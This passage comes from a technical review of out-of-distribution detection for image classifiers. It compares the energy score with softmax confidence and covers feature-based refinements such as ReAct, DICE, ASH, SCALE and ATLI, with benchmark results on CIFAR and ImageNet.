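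Density training worked better on the features of a trained classifier than on raw pixels, with an average gain of 54% on realistic OOD images. Elflein and colleagues conclude that networks trained on pixels have difficulty learning what an image shows, and that class labels help them do so. This suggests that an ordinary classifier's energy score works because the labels shaped the classifier's features, whether or not the score measures density.

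### Making the score a likelihood

If features matter this much, one option is to model the density of the features $z$ instead of the density of images. Burapacheep and Li do this with a method called INK. They scale every feature vector to length 1, so that all inputs lie on the surface of a sphere, and give each class $j$ a mean direction $\mu_j$. They then assume that the features of each class follow a von Mises-Fisher distribution, a bell-shaped distribution on a sphere whose density falls off with the angle from the mean direction:

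$$p(z \mid y = j) \propto e^{\mu_j^{\top} z / \tau}$$

The constant $\tau$ controls how widely each class spreads and is the same for all of them. If the classes are equally common, the density of the features is the average of these class densities. Its logarithm, multiplied by $\tau$, is

$$\tau \log p(z) = \tau \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{\mu_j^{\top} z / \tau} + \text{constant}$$

The first term on the right is an energy score with logits $\mu_j^{\top} z$ and temperature $\tau$. Under these assumptions, it ranks inputs exactly by the density of their features.

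The proof depends on its assumptions, though, and the training doesn't enforce all of them. Burapacheep and Li still minimise cross-entropy, which rewards correct class probabilities given the features but doesn't constrain the overall distribution of the features. Fixing the length of the features limits how far the logits can shift together, but it doesn't make the features follow the assumed distribution. The theorem also concerns $p(z)$, so if the network maps an unfamiliar image to the same features as a familiar one, both get the same score.

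On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, a common type of image network, INK had an average FPR95 of 15.3% on far-OOD images, compared with 38.4% for the energy score. On a near-OOD set, INK had an FPR95 of 48.2%, compared with 60.6%. The likelihood interpretation can't explain all of this improvement, because Burapacheep and Li compared differently trained networks. The energy score came from a standard classifier, and INK from a network first trained to place images of the same class close together. KNN+ also uses a network trained in this way, but it scores an input by its distance to the nearest training features, and this score isn't presented as a likelihood. Its FPR95 on the far-OOD images was 21.9%, which is also well below that of the energy score.

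INK's other results were weaker. On CIFAR-100, its FPR95 was lower than the energy score's for far-OOD inputs (44.5% against 59.1%) but slightly higher for near-OOD inputs (61.8% against 59.3%). With a vision transformer on ImageNet, INK's FPR95 on far-OOD images was 38.6%, far lower than the energy score's 85.3%, but several detectors applied to the standard classifier got below 30%. A score with a likelihood interpretation can therefore perform worse than one without it.

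Lafon, Ramzi and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid Energy Based Model in the Feature Space for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, keep the original classifier and treat its energy score as a rough first estimate of the density of the features. A small additional network learns a correction $E_{\theta}(z)$, which they add to the energy:

$$E_{\text{corrected}}(z) = -S(z) + E_{\theta}(z)$$

They train the correction much as Grathwohl and colleagues train JEM, by lowering the energy of real features and raising the energy of features generated from the corrected model. A penalty keeps the correction small so it doesn't override the first estimate. Under this loss, a shift in the classifier's logits is no longer harmless, because the correction has to compensate for it. On CIFAR-10, the correction lowered the energy score's FPR95 by 3.2 percentage points for near-OOD inputs and 1.2 for far-OOD inputs.

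## What inside the network separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs?

The logits come from the features through a single linear layer, so whatever lets the energy score separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs must already be present in the features. If $z$ is an input's feature vector, and $w_k$ and $b_k$ are the weights and bias of class $k$, the logit is

$$f_k = w_k^{\top} z + b_k = \lVert w_k \rVert \, \lVert z \rVert \cos\theta_k + b_k$$

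Here $\lVert z \rVert$ is the length (norm) of the feature vector, and $\theta_k$ is the angle between that vector and the weights for class $k$. Because the weights and biases are the same for every input, an input gets low logits if its feature vector is short or doesn't point towards any class.

The length of the feature vector can affect the energy score much more than it affects softmax confidence. Suppose the biases are zero and an image has logits (4, −2, −2). Doubling every feature doubles the logits to (8, −4, −4), which raises the energy score from 4.0 to 8.0. Softmax confidence was already 99.5%, so it can rise by only half a percentage point. In general, the energy score rises with length if the average of the logits, weighted by the class probabilities, is positive. This weighted average is never below the plain mean of the logits, which weight decay pushes towards zero, so a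 longer feature vector normally gives a higher score.

Training also tends to lengthen the feature vectors of familiar images. Once a training image's true class has the largest logit, lengthening the image's feature vector widens the gap between that logit and the others, which lowers the loss. Training doesn't directly lengthen the feature vectors of unfamiliar images, although changes to the shared weights may lengthen them too.

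Measurements fit this account. A network trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes produces much shorter feature vectors for the other four. In another network with classes split the same way, about ten features exceed 1 for an image from a known class, compared with about six for an image from a new class. But detection doesn't require length, since Burapacheep and Li's INK uses only the direction of the features and did better than the energy score on most of their tests.

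### The familiarity hypothesis

The familiarity hypothesis is a proposed explanation for the weaker features. According to this hypothesis, detectors based on the largest logit work mainly because unfamiliar images lack features the network has learned, rather than because the network detects new ones. For example, a CIFAR-10 network may have learned features that respond to wheels, wings and fur. An image of a house number activates few of them, so every logit stays low. The hypothesis also applies to the energy score, because that score usually follows the largest logit closely.

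One test traced the fall in the largest logit to particular features. A classifier learned eight kinds of object, including birds, boats and trains, while seven others, including cats and cars, served as OOD inputs. Blurring the object in familiar images showed which features depended on it. In the OOD image with the lowest score, the features that familiar objects normally activate lowered the logit by 6.2 below its usual level, while the other object-dependent features lowered it by 1.3 in total. Across all 857 OOD images, the features that familiar objects normally activate accounted for nearly all the variation in the score. Blurring leaves an object's outline intact, so the test could have missed features that respond only to outlines.

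The hypothesis also predicts that hiding a familiar object will cause false alarms. When blurred pictures of the known objects replaced the clear ones as ID inputs, AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.54, close to chance.

Other evidence is less specific. With ten CIFAR-100 classes as the known ones, adding 80 more classes to the training set raised the AUROC of the max logit from 0.76 to 0.89, even though the score still used only the ten original logits. Richer features should make familiar objects easier to recognise, as the hypothesis predicts, but they would also help a novelty detector. The Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an input's features lie from the nearest class average, did much worse than the max logit on CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 0.60 against 0.88, perhaps because distances include features that are irrelevant to the class. But KNN+, which also measures distances, beat the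 energy score on ImageNet in Burapacheep and Li's comparison, so the problem may be specific to the Mahalanobis method.

If the hypothesis is right, the energy score can't respond to something the network has no feature for. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) argues that detectors that rely on familiar features consistently miss anomalies that consist of something truly new. It proposes treating whatever the known features don't explain as further evidence of novelty, and reports that this reduces misses. The score can also stay high when a new object shares features with a known class.

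The final layer may also discard some of the evidence. In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) point out that small weights suppress features that don't help distinguish the known classes. For example, a feature with an activation of 5 and a weight of 0.01 adds only 0.05 to a logit, however unusual that activation is. Their detector therefore uses the features both before and after multiplication by the weights. Removing either part made detection worse.

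### Clipping activations that are too high

An unfamiliar input can activate few features and still get a high score if one of them is extremely strong. In *ReAct*, Sun, Guo and Li (2021) found that the features of an ImageNet network had nearly the same average activation on ID images. On OOD images, the averages varied far more, with sharp peaks at a few features.

ReAct caps each feature $z_i$ at a fixed ceiling $c$, replacing it with $\min(z_i, c)$, and then computes the logits and the energy score as usual. In a network with four features, a single class whose weights are all 1, and no bias, the energy score is the sum of the features.

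| Input | Features | Score | Features clipped at 1.5 | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4.0 | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4.0 |
| Unfamiliar | (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 6) | 6.6 | (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 1.5) | 2.1 |

Before clipping, the unfamiliar input has the higher score because of a single feature. Its feature vector is also longer, at 6.0 against 2.0, so a detector that used length alone would also be wrong. Clipping reverses the order of the scores without changing the familiar input. In a real network the weights have mixed signs, so clipping a feature can raise some logits and lower others.

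Sun and colleagues set the ceiling at a percentile of the activations on ID data. They chose the percentile using random noise in place of OOD images, rather than tuning it on the test sets as Liang and colleagues had for ODIN. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, the 90th percentile gave a ceiling of 1.0 and lowered the energy score's average FPR95 from 58.4% to 31.4%. The 95th percentile gave a ceiling of 1.5, as in the example, and an FPR95 of 35.4%. Clipping at the 65th percentile raised FPR95 to 74.6%, because it also removed much of the information the network uses to recognise familiar images. Even the best setting lowered classification accuracy from 75.1% to 73.8%, but a system can avoid this loss by clipping only for the detector and classifying with the original features.

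Sun and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation causes many of the peaks, because the mean and variance it uses come from the training data and can be badly wrong for OOD images. When they recomputed these statistics on a batch of OOD images, the peaks disappeared and AUROC for one test set rose from 0.90 to above 0.99. A detector can't do this, because it would have to know beforehand which images are OOD. Batch normalisation also can't be the whole explanation, since networks with two other kinds of normalisation showed irregular activations too. ReAct lowered FPR95 for both, from 66.3% to 51.6% for one and from 50.3% to 26.8% for the other.

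Sun and colleagues argue theoretically that clipping reduces OOD activations more than in-distribution ones, on average, because OOD activations have more extreme peaks. To extend this argument to the logits, they assume that each class's weights have a positive sum, and note that adding a constant to all the weights can ensure this without changing the class probabilities. However, it does change the energy score. Adding $a$ to every weight adds $a \sum_i z_i$ to every logit, a shift that doesn't affect the training loss, so the score then directly includes the total activation. They found that making this change before clipping improved detection, which suggests that the total activation is itself useful once the peaks are clipped.

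Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features*, introduce BATS, which clips activations from both sides, keeping each within $\lambda$ standard deviations of its mean before the ReLU. The batch normalisation layer already stores the mean and standard deviation, so BATS doesn't need to estimate the range from ID data. Zhu and colleagues argue that a classifier handles extreme activations poorly because they are rare in training. Clipping can therefore also prevent false alarms on unusual ID images.

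Choosing $\lambda$ involves a trade-off between reducing the variance and preserving the average feature. Under the BATS formulas for normally distributed activations, clipping at one standard deviation cuts the variance to 52% of its original value but lowers the average feature by 0.08 standard deviations. Clipping at two standard deviations lowers the average by only 0.01, but 92% of the variance remains. On ImageNet, BATS lowered average FPR95 by up to 5.1 percentage points compared with the best earlier method.

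### Keeping the weights that matter

Many weak features together can also distort the score. *DICE* (Sun and Li, 2021) examined each feature's contribution to a class logit, which is the feature multiplied by its weight for that class. For an ID image of an airplane, a small subset of features supplied most of the airplane logit. For OOD images, many features that normally contribute little made contributions that varied widely. The resulting logits were spread widely enough to overlap with those of ID images.

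DICE averages each weight's contribution to its class's logit over the in-distribution data, keeps the weights with the largest averages and sets the rest to zero. It then computes the energy score from the reduced layer. Unlike ReAct, which applies the same ceiling whatever the class, DICE can keep a feature's weight for "truck" and remove its weight for "bird".

On the same ImageNet network as ReAct, DICE lowered FPR95 from 58.4% to 34.8%, and the two methods together reached 27.3%. On CIFAR-100, DICE lowered FPR95 from 68.5% to 49.7%. Dropping 10% of the weights produced much of the CIFAR-100 improvement, but detection began to worsen when 99% were dropped.

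DICE discards small contributions as noise, but Rabinowitz and colleagues recover information from features that small weights suppress. These findings are compatible because many small, erratic contributions can make a sum noisier and still contain information that a detector can use by examining them separately.

### Pruning and rescaling

Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022), in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, edit the features of each input without using any statistics from the training data. Their method, ASH, sets most of the features to zero, often 90% of them, and keeps only the strongest. It has three versions:

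- ASH-P leaves the remaining features unchanged.
- ASH-B gives them all the same value, chosen so that their total equals the total before pruning.
- ASH-S multiplies them by $e^r$, where $r$ is the total before pruning divided by the total after it.

Djurisic and colleagues tested ASH on the same ResNet-50 and OOD datasets used to test ReAct and DICE. iNaturalist contains photographs of plants and other living things. The figures are FPR95 values, and the averages also include two scene datasets.

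| Method | iNaturalist | Textures | Average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 55.7% | 53.7% | 58.4% |
| ReAct | 20.4% | 47.3% | 31.4% |
| DICE | 25.6% | 31.7% | 34.8% |
| ASH-P | 44.6% | 42.1% | 50.3% |
| ASH-B | 14.2% | 21.2% | 22.7% |
| ASH-S | 11.5% | 11.9% | 22.8% |

ReAct helped much less on textures than on iNaturalist, so activation peaks can't be the only reason the energy score fails. In ASH, pruning alone gave a modest gain, and most of the benefit came from changing the features that remained.

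Djurisic and colleagues offered no mechanism for this. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement*, traced it to the factor $r$, which measures how evenly the activations are spread. $r$ is close to 1 when a few features make up almost all of the total activation, because removing the others barely changes it. It is larger when many features are active and the strongest hold a smaller share. Their method, SCALE, therefore keeps all the features and multiplies each by $e^r$.

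In the four-feature example, suppose SCALE computes $r$ from the single strongest feature, and the familiar input is slightly uneven, at (1.1, 1, 1, 0.9). Its total is 4, so $r = 4/1.1 = 3.6$, and scaling raises its score from 4 to about 152. The unfamiliar input has $r = 6.6/6 = 1.1$, and its score rises from 6.6 to about 20. Having so few features exaggerates the numbers, but the order reverses because, as with ReAct, the unfamiliar input's total comes almost entirely from one feature.

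Xu and colleagues prove that $r$ is larger for ID inputs than for OOD inputs if activations before the ReLU are normally distributed and have a higher ratio of mean to standard deviation for ID inputs. Measurements on an ImageNet network broadly supported both assumptions, but they may not hold for other networks or other kinds of OOD input.

They also conclude that pruning harms detection. In their tests, AUROC fell steadily as they pruned more features without rescaling, whereas rescaling without pruning raised it until the cutoff reached about the 85th percentile. This conflicts with the results of Djurisic and colleagues, where ASH-P beat the plain energy score. Both teams agree that rescaling matters more than pruning. Rescaling also keeps the order of the logits, apart from the effect of the biases, so the predicted class rarely changes.

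These gains were not universal. In later benchmark results on CIFAR-10, all four methods had a lower AUROC than the plain energy score.

### How training changes the size of the logits

The training recipe affects how large the logits become. In the CIFAR-100 experiment with 80 extra classes, the average activation rose from 0.34 to 0.51, although the architecture stayed the same.

Label smoothing puts a limit on the logits of familiar images. Ordinary training aims for a probability of 1 for the true class, which no finite logits can reach, so a larger lead always lowers the loss. Label smoothing moves a small share $\varepsilon$ of the target probability from the true class and spreads it evenly over all $K$ classes. The loss is then lowest when the true class leads every other class by

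$$\log \frac{1 - \varepsilon + \varepsilon/K}{\varepsilon/K}$$

With ten classes and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the ideal lead is 4.5. If the mean logit is zero, a perfectly fitted training image has an energy score of about 4.2, and any larger lead would raise the loss. The loss doesn't limit the scores of unfamiliar images, which could in principle be higher. Label smoothing therefore removes one way that training raises the scores of familiar inputs above those of unfamiliar ones, although its net effect also depends on how it changes the features.

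The energy score's performance also depends on the network's architecture. Gursoy and Mansard applied the score to four ImageNet classifiers and averaged AUROC over near-OOD and far-OOD inputs. The average was 0.92 for RegNet and 0.83 for ResNet-50, which are convolutional networks, but only 0.77 for Swin-T and 0.71 for ViT-B/16, which are transformers. The AUROC of softmax confidence varied less, from 0.80 to 0.87. SCALE raised the energy score's AUROC from 0.83 to 0.89 on ResNet-50 but lowered it from 0.71 to 0.67 on ViT-B/16.

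A likely reason is that vision transformers normalise their features shortly before the final layer, which evens out differences in length. The features can also be negative. When they are, their total no longer measures how active they are, so the ratio $r$ is no longer meaningful.

Some teams change the training to make the score work better. Xu and colleagues fine-tune a trained network using ISH, which gives images with a high $r$ more influence on the weights of the final layer. They report AUROC gains on ImageNet of 1.9 percentage points for near-OOD inputs and 0.7 for far-OOD inputs. *AdaSCALE* (2025), which presents a later variant of SCALE, reports that a ResNet-50 trained with ISH and scored with SCALE had an AUROC of 0.96 for far-OOD inputs but still only 0.76 for near-OOD ones.

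Xu and Yang (2026), in *Shaping Parameter Contribution Patterns for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, start from the same observation as DICE, that a few contributions supply most of a logit, but draw the opposite conclusion from it. They regard this concentration as a weakness, because an unfamiliar input needs to trigger only a few dominant weights to get a high score. Their method, SPCP, caps every contribution during training:

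$$\bar{c}_{ik} = \min(w_{ik} z_i, \lambda)$$

Here $w_{ik}$ is the weight from feature $i$ to class $k$. The cap $\lambda$ follows a high percentile of the contributions during training and stays in place afterward. ReAct also limits overly large values, but only after the network has learned to depend on them. Because this cap applies during training, the network can't classify an image confidently through one dominant feature and has to learn to use more features.

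On CIFAR-10, SPCP raised the energy score's AUROC from 0.88 to 0.92 for near-OOD inputs and from 0.91 to 0.95 for far-OOD inputs. On 200 ImageNet classes, the near-OOD AUROC stayed at 0.83 and the far-OOD AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.915. Dominant contributions may therefore explain more of the errors on small datasets than on larger ones.

### Class offsets and TriScore

Gursoy and Mansard's correction for class offsets, which subtracts each class's average logit on ID data, has a simple meaning in terms of features. If $\bar{z}$ is the average ID feature vector, the average logit of class $k$ is $w_k^{\top}\bar{z} + b_k$. Subtracting it cancels the bias and leaves

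$$\tilde{f}_k = w_k^{\top}(z - \bar{z})$$

The corrected score measures an input's features relative to the average features of familiar images instead of zero. An input with average features gets a logit of zero for every class, and so a score of $\log K$. If the class weights add up to zero, as weight decay encourages, this is the lowest possible score. This fits plots of several networks' features, where known classes form clusters around the edge and new classes lie mostly in the middle.

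Gursoy and Mansard's detector, TriScore, combines the correction with two signals that the energy score lacks. The first is the gap between the largest logit and the next four, relative to how quickly a small change in the features would close it. The second is how much the prediction changes when the image is mirrored or slightly cropped. TriScore compares each of the three signals with its usual range on ID images and gives the most weight to the one furthest outside its range.

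The combination was most useful on images that an attacker had altered slightly to make the classifier fail. Averaged over ten kinds of attack, TriScore had the highest AUROC of 16 detectors on all four networks, between 0.62 and 0.72, compared with 0.55 to 0.70 for the plain energy score. These attackers targeted only the classifier, and Gursoy and Mansard found that an attacker who also targets TriScore can defeat it. On ordinary OOD images, seven of the 15 other detectors had a higher average AUROC than TriScore. Gursoy and Mansard recommend class-centred energy as one part of a combined detector, not as a replacement for the plain energy score.

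## How much better is energy than softmax confidence?

Liu and colleagues proposed the energy score as a direct replacement for softmax confidence, and their main experiment in 2020 compared the two on the same trained networks. The first network was a WideResNet, a type of convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way. They computed both scores from its logits, so any difference in detection came from the formula.

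The OOD images came from six sets: Textures, SVHN, Places365, iSUN and two sets from LSUN, one of cropped photographs and one of shrunken ones. LSUN and iSUN are collections of scene photographs.

| OOD set | FPR95, softmax confidence | FPR95, energy | AUROC, softmax confidence | AUROC, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 59.3% | 52.8% | 0.885 | 0.852 |
| SVHN | 48.5% | 35.6% | 0.919 | 0.910 |
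| Places365 | 59.5% | 40.1% | 0.882 | 0.899 |
| LSUN-Crop | 30.8% | 8.3% | 0.957 | 0.984 |
| LSUN-Resize | 52.2% | 27.6% | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| iSUN | 56.0% | 33.7% | 0.898 | 0.926 |
| Average | 51.0% | 33.0% | 0.909 | 0.919 |

The detector missed a third of the OOD images with energy and half with softmax confidence. AUROC improved by only one percentage point on average, and it fell on Textures and SVHN. For a network trained on SVHN, energy lowered FPR95 on all six OOD sets, from 22.5% to 13.8% on average, and raised the average AUROC from 0.963 to 0.972.

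On CIFAR-100, average FPR95 fell from 80.4% to 73.6%, but about three quarters of that improvement came from LSUN-Crop, where FPR95 fell from 66.5% to 35.3%. Over the other five sets, the average fell only from 83.2% to 81.3%, and on SVHN it rose slightly. AUROC improved on all six sets, from 0.755 to 0.796 on average.

ODIN, which adds a temperature and small pixel shifts to softmax confidence, came close to energy, with an average FPR95 of 35.7% on CIFAR-10 and 74.6% on CIFAR-100. For both networks, ODIN had a lower FPR95 than energy on four of the six test sets, but energy had the better average because it did much better on Places365 and LSUN-Crop. Energy matched ODIN without any settings to tune, which was a good reason to prefer it. Fine-tuning the network on example outliers made a far bigger difference than using either score, and lowered the CIFAR-10 average to 3.3%.

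The comparison also depends on the choice of OOD sets. All six consist of textures, digits or scenes, which Zhang and colleagues would class as far-OOD for a CIFAR-10 network. They left LSUN-Resize out of their own benchmark because its images contain obvious artefacts, which they think make detection trivial. Softmax confidence accepted 52% of these images, so detection evidently wasn't trivial for it. But a score can do well on such a set by responding to the artefacts, which would be of little use on ordinary photographs.

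### How FPR95 and AUROC can disagree

On Textures, energy had a better FPR95 than softmax confidence but a worse AUROC. This can happen because FPR95 depends only on how many OOD inputs pass one threshold, while AUROC also depends on how far past it they score.

FPR95 and AUROC can rank two scores differently. Suppose there are five ID and five OOD inputs. Score A puts three of the OOD inputs between the lowest and second-lowest ID inputs and the other two below every ID input. Score B puts two OOD inputs above every ID input and the other three below them all. B has the better FPR95, at 40% compared with 60% for A. But A has the better AUROC, at 0.88 compared with 0.60 for B, because the OOD input scores higher in only three of the 25 ID-OOD pairs under A and in ten under B.

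On Textures, this happened because energy let fewer textures through than softmax confidence did, but ranked those it let through higher. Subtracting AUROC from 1 gives the share of ID images that an average OOD image outscores, which for Textures was 11.5% with softmax confidence and 14.8% with energy. A texture below the threshold can outscore at most 5% of the CIFAR-10 images, so most of each total must come from the textures above it. The average accepted texture must have outscored between 24% and 28% of the CIFAR-10 images with energy, and between 16% and 19% with softmax confidence. Strong activation peaks like those that ReAct clips could have this effect, although Liu and colleagues didn't test for them.

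Energy's advantage on Textures therefore depends on the threshold. At some stricter threshold that flags more than 5% of familiar images, softmax confidence must catch more textures than energy does. A hospital willing to have a doctor check every fifth scan should compare the scores at the threshold that flags that many scans instead of relying on FPR95.

### Near-OOD and far-OOD in OpenOOD

Zhang and colleagues compared the two scores while testing about 40 methods under the same rules. They trained a ResNet-18 three times each on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 200-class subset of ImageNet, and averaged the results. For the full ImageNet, they used an existing ResNet-50. The figures below are AUROC.

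| Training data | Near-OOD, softmax confidence | Near-OOD, energy | Far-OOD, softmax confidence | Far-OOD, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.880 | 0.876 | 0.907 | 0.912 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.803 | 0.809 | 0.778 | 0.798 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 0.833 | 0.825 | 0.901 | 0.909 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.760 | 0.759 | 0.852 | 0.895 |

Energy did better than softmax confidence on far-OOD images in all four cases, by 0.5 to 4.2 percentage points. On near-OOD images it did slightly worse in three of the four. Some of these gaps are too small to mean much. On CIFAR-10, for example, energy's AUROC varied between training runs about as much as it differed from softmax confidence's.

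The familiarity hypothesis would explain energy's advantage on far-OOD images, which activate few of the learned features. An image of an unfamiliar animal activates many of them, so its logits may be as large as a familiar animal's. Its softmax confidence can still be lower, because softmax splits the probability among several animal classes.

The largest logit alone provides most of energy's advantage on far-OOD images. On the full ImageNet, the max logit had an AUROC of 0.765 for near-OOD and 0.896 for far-OOD images, slightly above energy on both. It was also slightly ahead on the 200-class subset and almost level with energy on CIFAR-10. So in these tests, combining the largest logit with the others, as energy does, added nothing useful. ODIN matched energy on far-OOD images for the full ImageNet, at 0.895, but had a lower near-OOD AUROC in all four cases.

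Temperature scaling can also improve softmax confidence while still producing probabilities. It divides the logits by a constant, fitted on ID data so that the reported confidence matches the network's accuracy. On the full ImageNet, this raised near-OOD AUROC from 0.760 to 0.771, above energy's 0.759, and far-OOD AUROC from 0.852 to 0.876, still below energy's 0.895. Comparing energy with unscaled softmax confidence therefore somewhat understates how well softmax confidence can perform.

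Changing the training data can matter more than choosing between energy and softmax confidence. AugMix, a method that trains the network on randomly altered mixtures of each image, raised the near-OOD AUROC of softmax confidence on ImageNet from 0.760 to 0.775. Switching to energy without changing the training lowered the AUROC by 0.001.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a "full-spectrum" test, which adds corrupted, restyled and newly collected pictures of the known classes to the ID images. A good detector should accept these. The near-OOD AUROC of softmax confidence on ImageNet fell from 0.760 to 0.608, a drop far larger than any difference between energy and softmax confidence in the table. Most other detectors also lost more than 10%.

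### OOD images from inside ImageNet

The hardest recent test comes from Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), who looked for OOD images among ImageNet's labelling mistakes in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*. An earlier project had relabelled ImageNet's 50,000-image validation set, which researchers normally treat as ID, and had failed to assign 2,597 images to any of the 1,000 classes. Some of these had no correct label available. For example, one image labelled "electric ray" shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish that isn't an ImageNet class.

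Two annotators examined each of the 2,597 images independently. They had a description from the language model GPT-5.4, the results of a reverse image search, the original label, and two lists of ImageNet classes that someone might confuse with the object. When they disagreed, a third annotator joined them, and they kept a verdict only if all three agreed. They found that 962 images showed an ImageNet class and set aside another 980 as ambiguous. The remaining 655 show objects that the annotators could name and that belong to no ImageNet class. More than half of these are close relatives of the class in the original label, such as a tayra labelled as a weasel or a concert tuba labelled as a French horn.

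ImageNet's makers collected these pictures together with the rest, so the pictures differ little from the ID images in style or resolution, and a detector has to rely on what they show. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 21 detectors on eight supervised networks, meaning their classifiers were trained on ImageNet's labels. ResNet-50 was trained on ImageNet alone, while the other seven were first trained on larger image collections.

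| Network | FPR95, softmax confidence | FPR95, energy | AUROC, softmax confidence | AUROC, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 85.8% | 88.9% | 0.718 | 0.715 |
| SwinV2-B | 78.0% | 73.4% | 0.717 | 0.691 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 78.0% | 70.8% | 0.737 | 0.716 |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 77.3% | 69.9% | 0.735 | 0.708 |
| ViT-B/16 | 78.3% | 74.5% | 0.755 | 0.783 |
| DINOv2-g | 79.1% | 71.1% | 0.757 | 0.770 |
| EVA02-L | 70.5% | 67.2% | 0.744 | 0.689 |
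| DINOv3-7B | 80.2% | 70.8% | 0.753 | 0.792 |

Energy had a lower FPR95 than softmax confidence on seven of the eight networks, with an average of 73.3% compared with 78.4%. But its AUROC was higher on only three networks and slightly lower on average. The two measures disagreed in the same way on Textures in 2020. The max logit had an average FPR95 of 73.9%, close to energy's, and its average AUROC of 0.743 was slightly higher than that of the other two scores.

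These percentages are imprecise because the test has only 655 OOD images. Rozumnyi and colleagues calculate a 95% margin of error of up to 3.9 points for each FPR95. The comparison between the two scores is somewhat more reliable because both rank the same images, but the 3.1-point gap on ResNet-50 still amounts to only about 20 images.

None of the detectors did well. The lowest FPR95 for any pair of supervised network and detector was 64.4%, from DINOv3-7B with a version of the Mahalanobis distance, and none of 22 further networks did better. Vision-language models, which match images to text, reached 51.3%, but only when given a long list of names of likely OOD objects. On five of the eight networks, energy's FPR95 was within 2.4 percentage points of the lowest among the 21 detectors.

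The activation-editing methods, which had greatly improved the energy score on other ImageNet tests, were the weakest group here. A random score would have an FPR95 of 95%. ASH-S was slightly worse than that on four networks and averaged 92%, and DICE averaged 90%. ReAct and SCALE averaged 75% and 77%, also worse than the plain energy score. ReAct had worked well on the ResNet-50 architecture before, but here it accepted 96.9% of the OOD images with a ResNet-50. Both the network's training and the OOD images were different this time, so either could be responsible. SCALE helped on two networks, lowering energy's FPR95 from 74.5% to 70.8% on ViT-B/16 and from 88.9% to 86.3% on ResNet-50.

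The test is deliberately extreme, so its figures shouldn't be read as typical. With EVA02-L, the best detector had an FPR95 of 65.0% on these images, but 16.9% on NINCO, a hand-checked set of OOD images for ImageNet, and 1.2% on a set of plant photographs. Other popular sets make detectors look worse than they are because they include pictures of ImageNet classes, which a detector is right to accept. For EVA02-L and eleven such sets, the lowest FPR95 values averaged 22.6% on the full sets and 12.2% on smaller samples with those pictures removed.

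The 655 images also may not be OOD in the statistical sense. They come from the same collection process as the training images, which probably include similar labelling mistakes. If a network saw a few tayras labelled as weasels during training, it is applying what it was taught when it accepts another tayra. The images are still outside the list of classes, and a user would still want them flagged, but a score that measured familiarity perfectly might accept many of them.

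### Why the best score changes with the network

Shijo and colleagues compared softmax confidence, the max logit and energy on six ImageNet networks, averaging over six OOD sets. The figures are FPR95.

| Network | Softmax confidence | Max logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50d | 77.8% | 80.3% | 86.1% |
| MobileNetV3 | 75.0% | 66.4% | 64.3% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 56.8% | 55.9% | 63.7% |
| Vision transformer | 45.2% | 39.9% | 40.9% |
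| Swin transformer | 54.2% | 47.9% | 48.7% |
| Eva | 40.9% | 36.6% | 34.8% |

Energy was best of the three on MobileNetV3 and Eva, and worst on ResNet-50d and EfficientNetV2. By AUROC, softmax confidence was best on every network except MobileNetV3.

The differences come from how the scores treat the other 999 logits. Each one usually has little effect on energy, but together they can matter. The following example has one large logit and 999 smaller, equal ones.

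| Image | Largest logit | Each of the others | Softmax confidence | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 10 | 2 | 0.75 | 10.3 |
| Unfamiliar, other logits higher | 8 | 4 | 0.05 | 11.0 |
| Unfamiliar, other logits lower | 8 | −1 | 0.89 | 8.1 |

The max logit ranks both unfamiliar images below the familiar one. Energy ranks the first unfamiliar image too high because its 999 smaller logits are moderately high and add 3.0 to its score. Softmax confidence ranks that image correctly but ranks the second too high, because its smaller logits are so low that the top class gets nearly all the probability. Energy therefore suits a network whose smaller logits tend to fall on unfamiliar images, and softmax confidence suits one where they tend to rise.

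Shijo and colleagues sorted the 1,000 logits of each image by size and checked how well each position alone separated ID from OOD images. On Eva, the 190th and 900th largest logits worked about as well as the largest, but the 2nd and 350th overlapped heavily between ID and OOD images. On ResNet-50d, the 350th also worked well. When they combined the largest logit with the others, ResNet-50d did better with the others counted negatively, as in softmax confidence, while MobileNetV3 did better with them counted positively, as in energy.

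Their own method, ATLI, makes this choice separately for each network. Instead of real OOD images, it uses half-and-half blends of two training images, along with artificial feature vectors that are unlikely under the training data. ATLI puts the logits at each position on a common scale, keeps the 10% of positions that best separate real from artificial inputs, and gives each one a plus or minus sign according to which group has the higher average. It then adds their signed average to the largest logit.

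Across the six networks, ATLI's FPR95 averaged 47.8%, compared with 54.5% for the max logit, 56.4% for energy and 58.3% for softmax confidence. It did about as well with only 1,000 training images. The artificial inputs are an imperfect guide, though, and on MobileNetV3 ATLI's FPR95 was 65.4%, slightly worse than plain energy's.

### The margin to expect

Rozumnyi et al. and Shijo et al. together tested 14 cases in which energy replaced softmax confidence on an ImageNet network. FPR95 fell in 11 cases and rose in three. The median change was a fall of about five points, and the changes ranged from a fall of 10.6 points to a rise of 8.2. AUROC improved in only four cases. The 18-point fall in FPR95 on CIFAR-10 in 2020 is well outside this range, so it is a poor guide to what energy will gain on a larger network.

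A fall of five points means the detector catches 50 more of every 1,000 OOD images. If the images were as hard as those in Fi-ImageNet-1k, it would still miss more than 700. The benefit may be larger for images that plainly differ from the training classes, as it was in OpenOOD.

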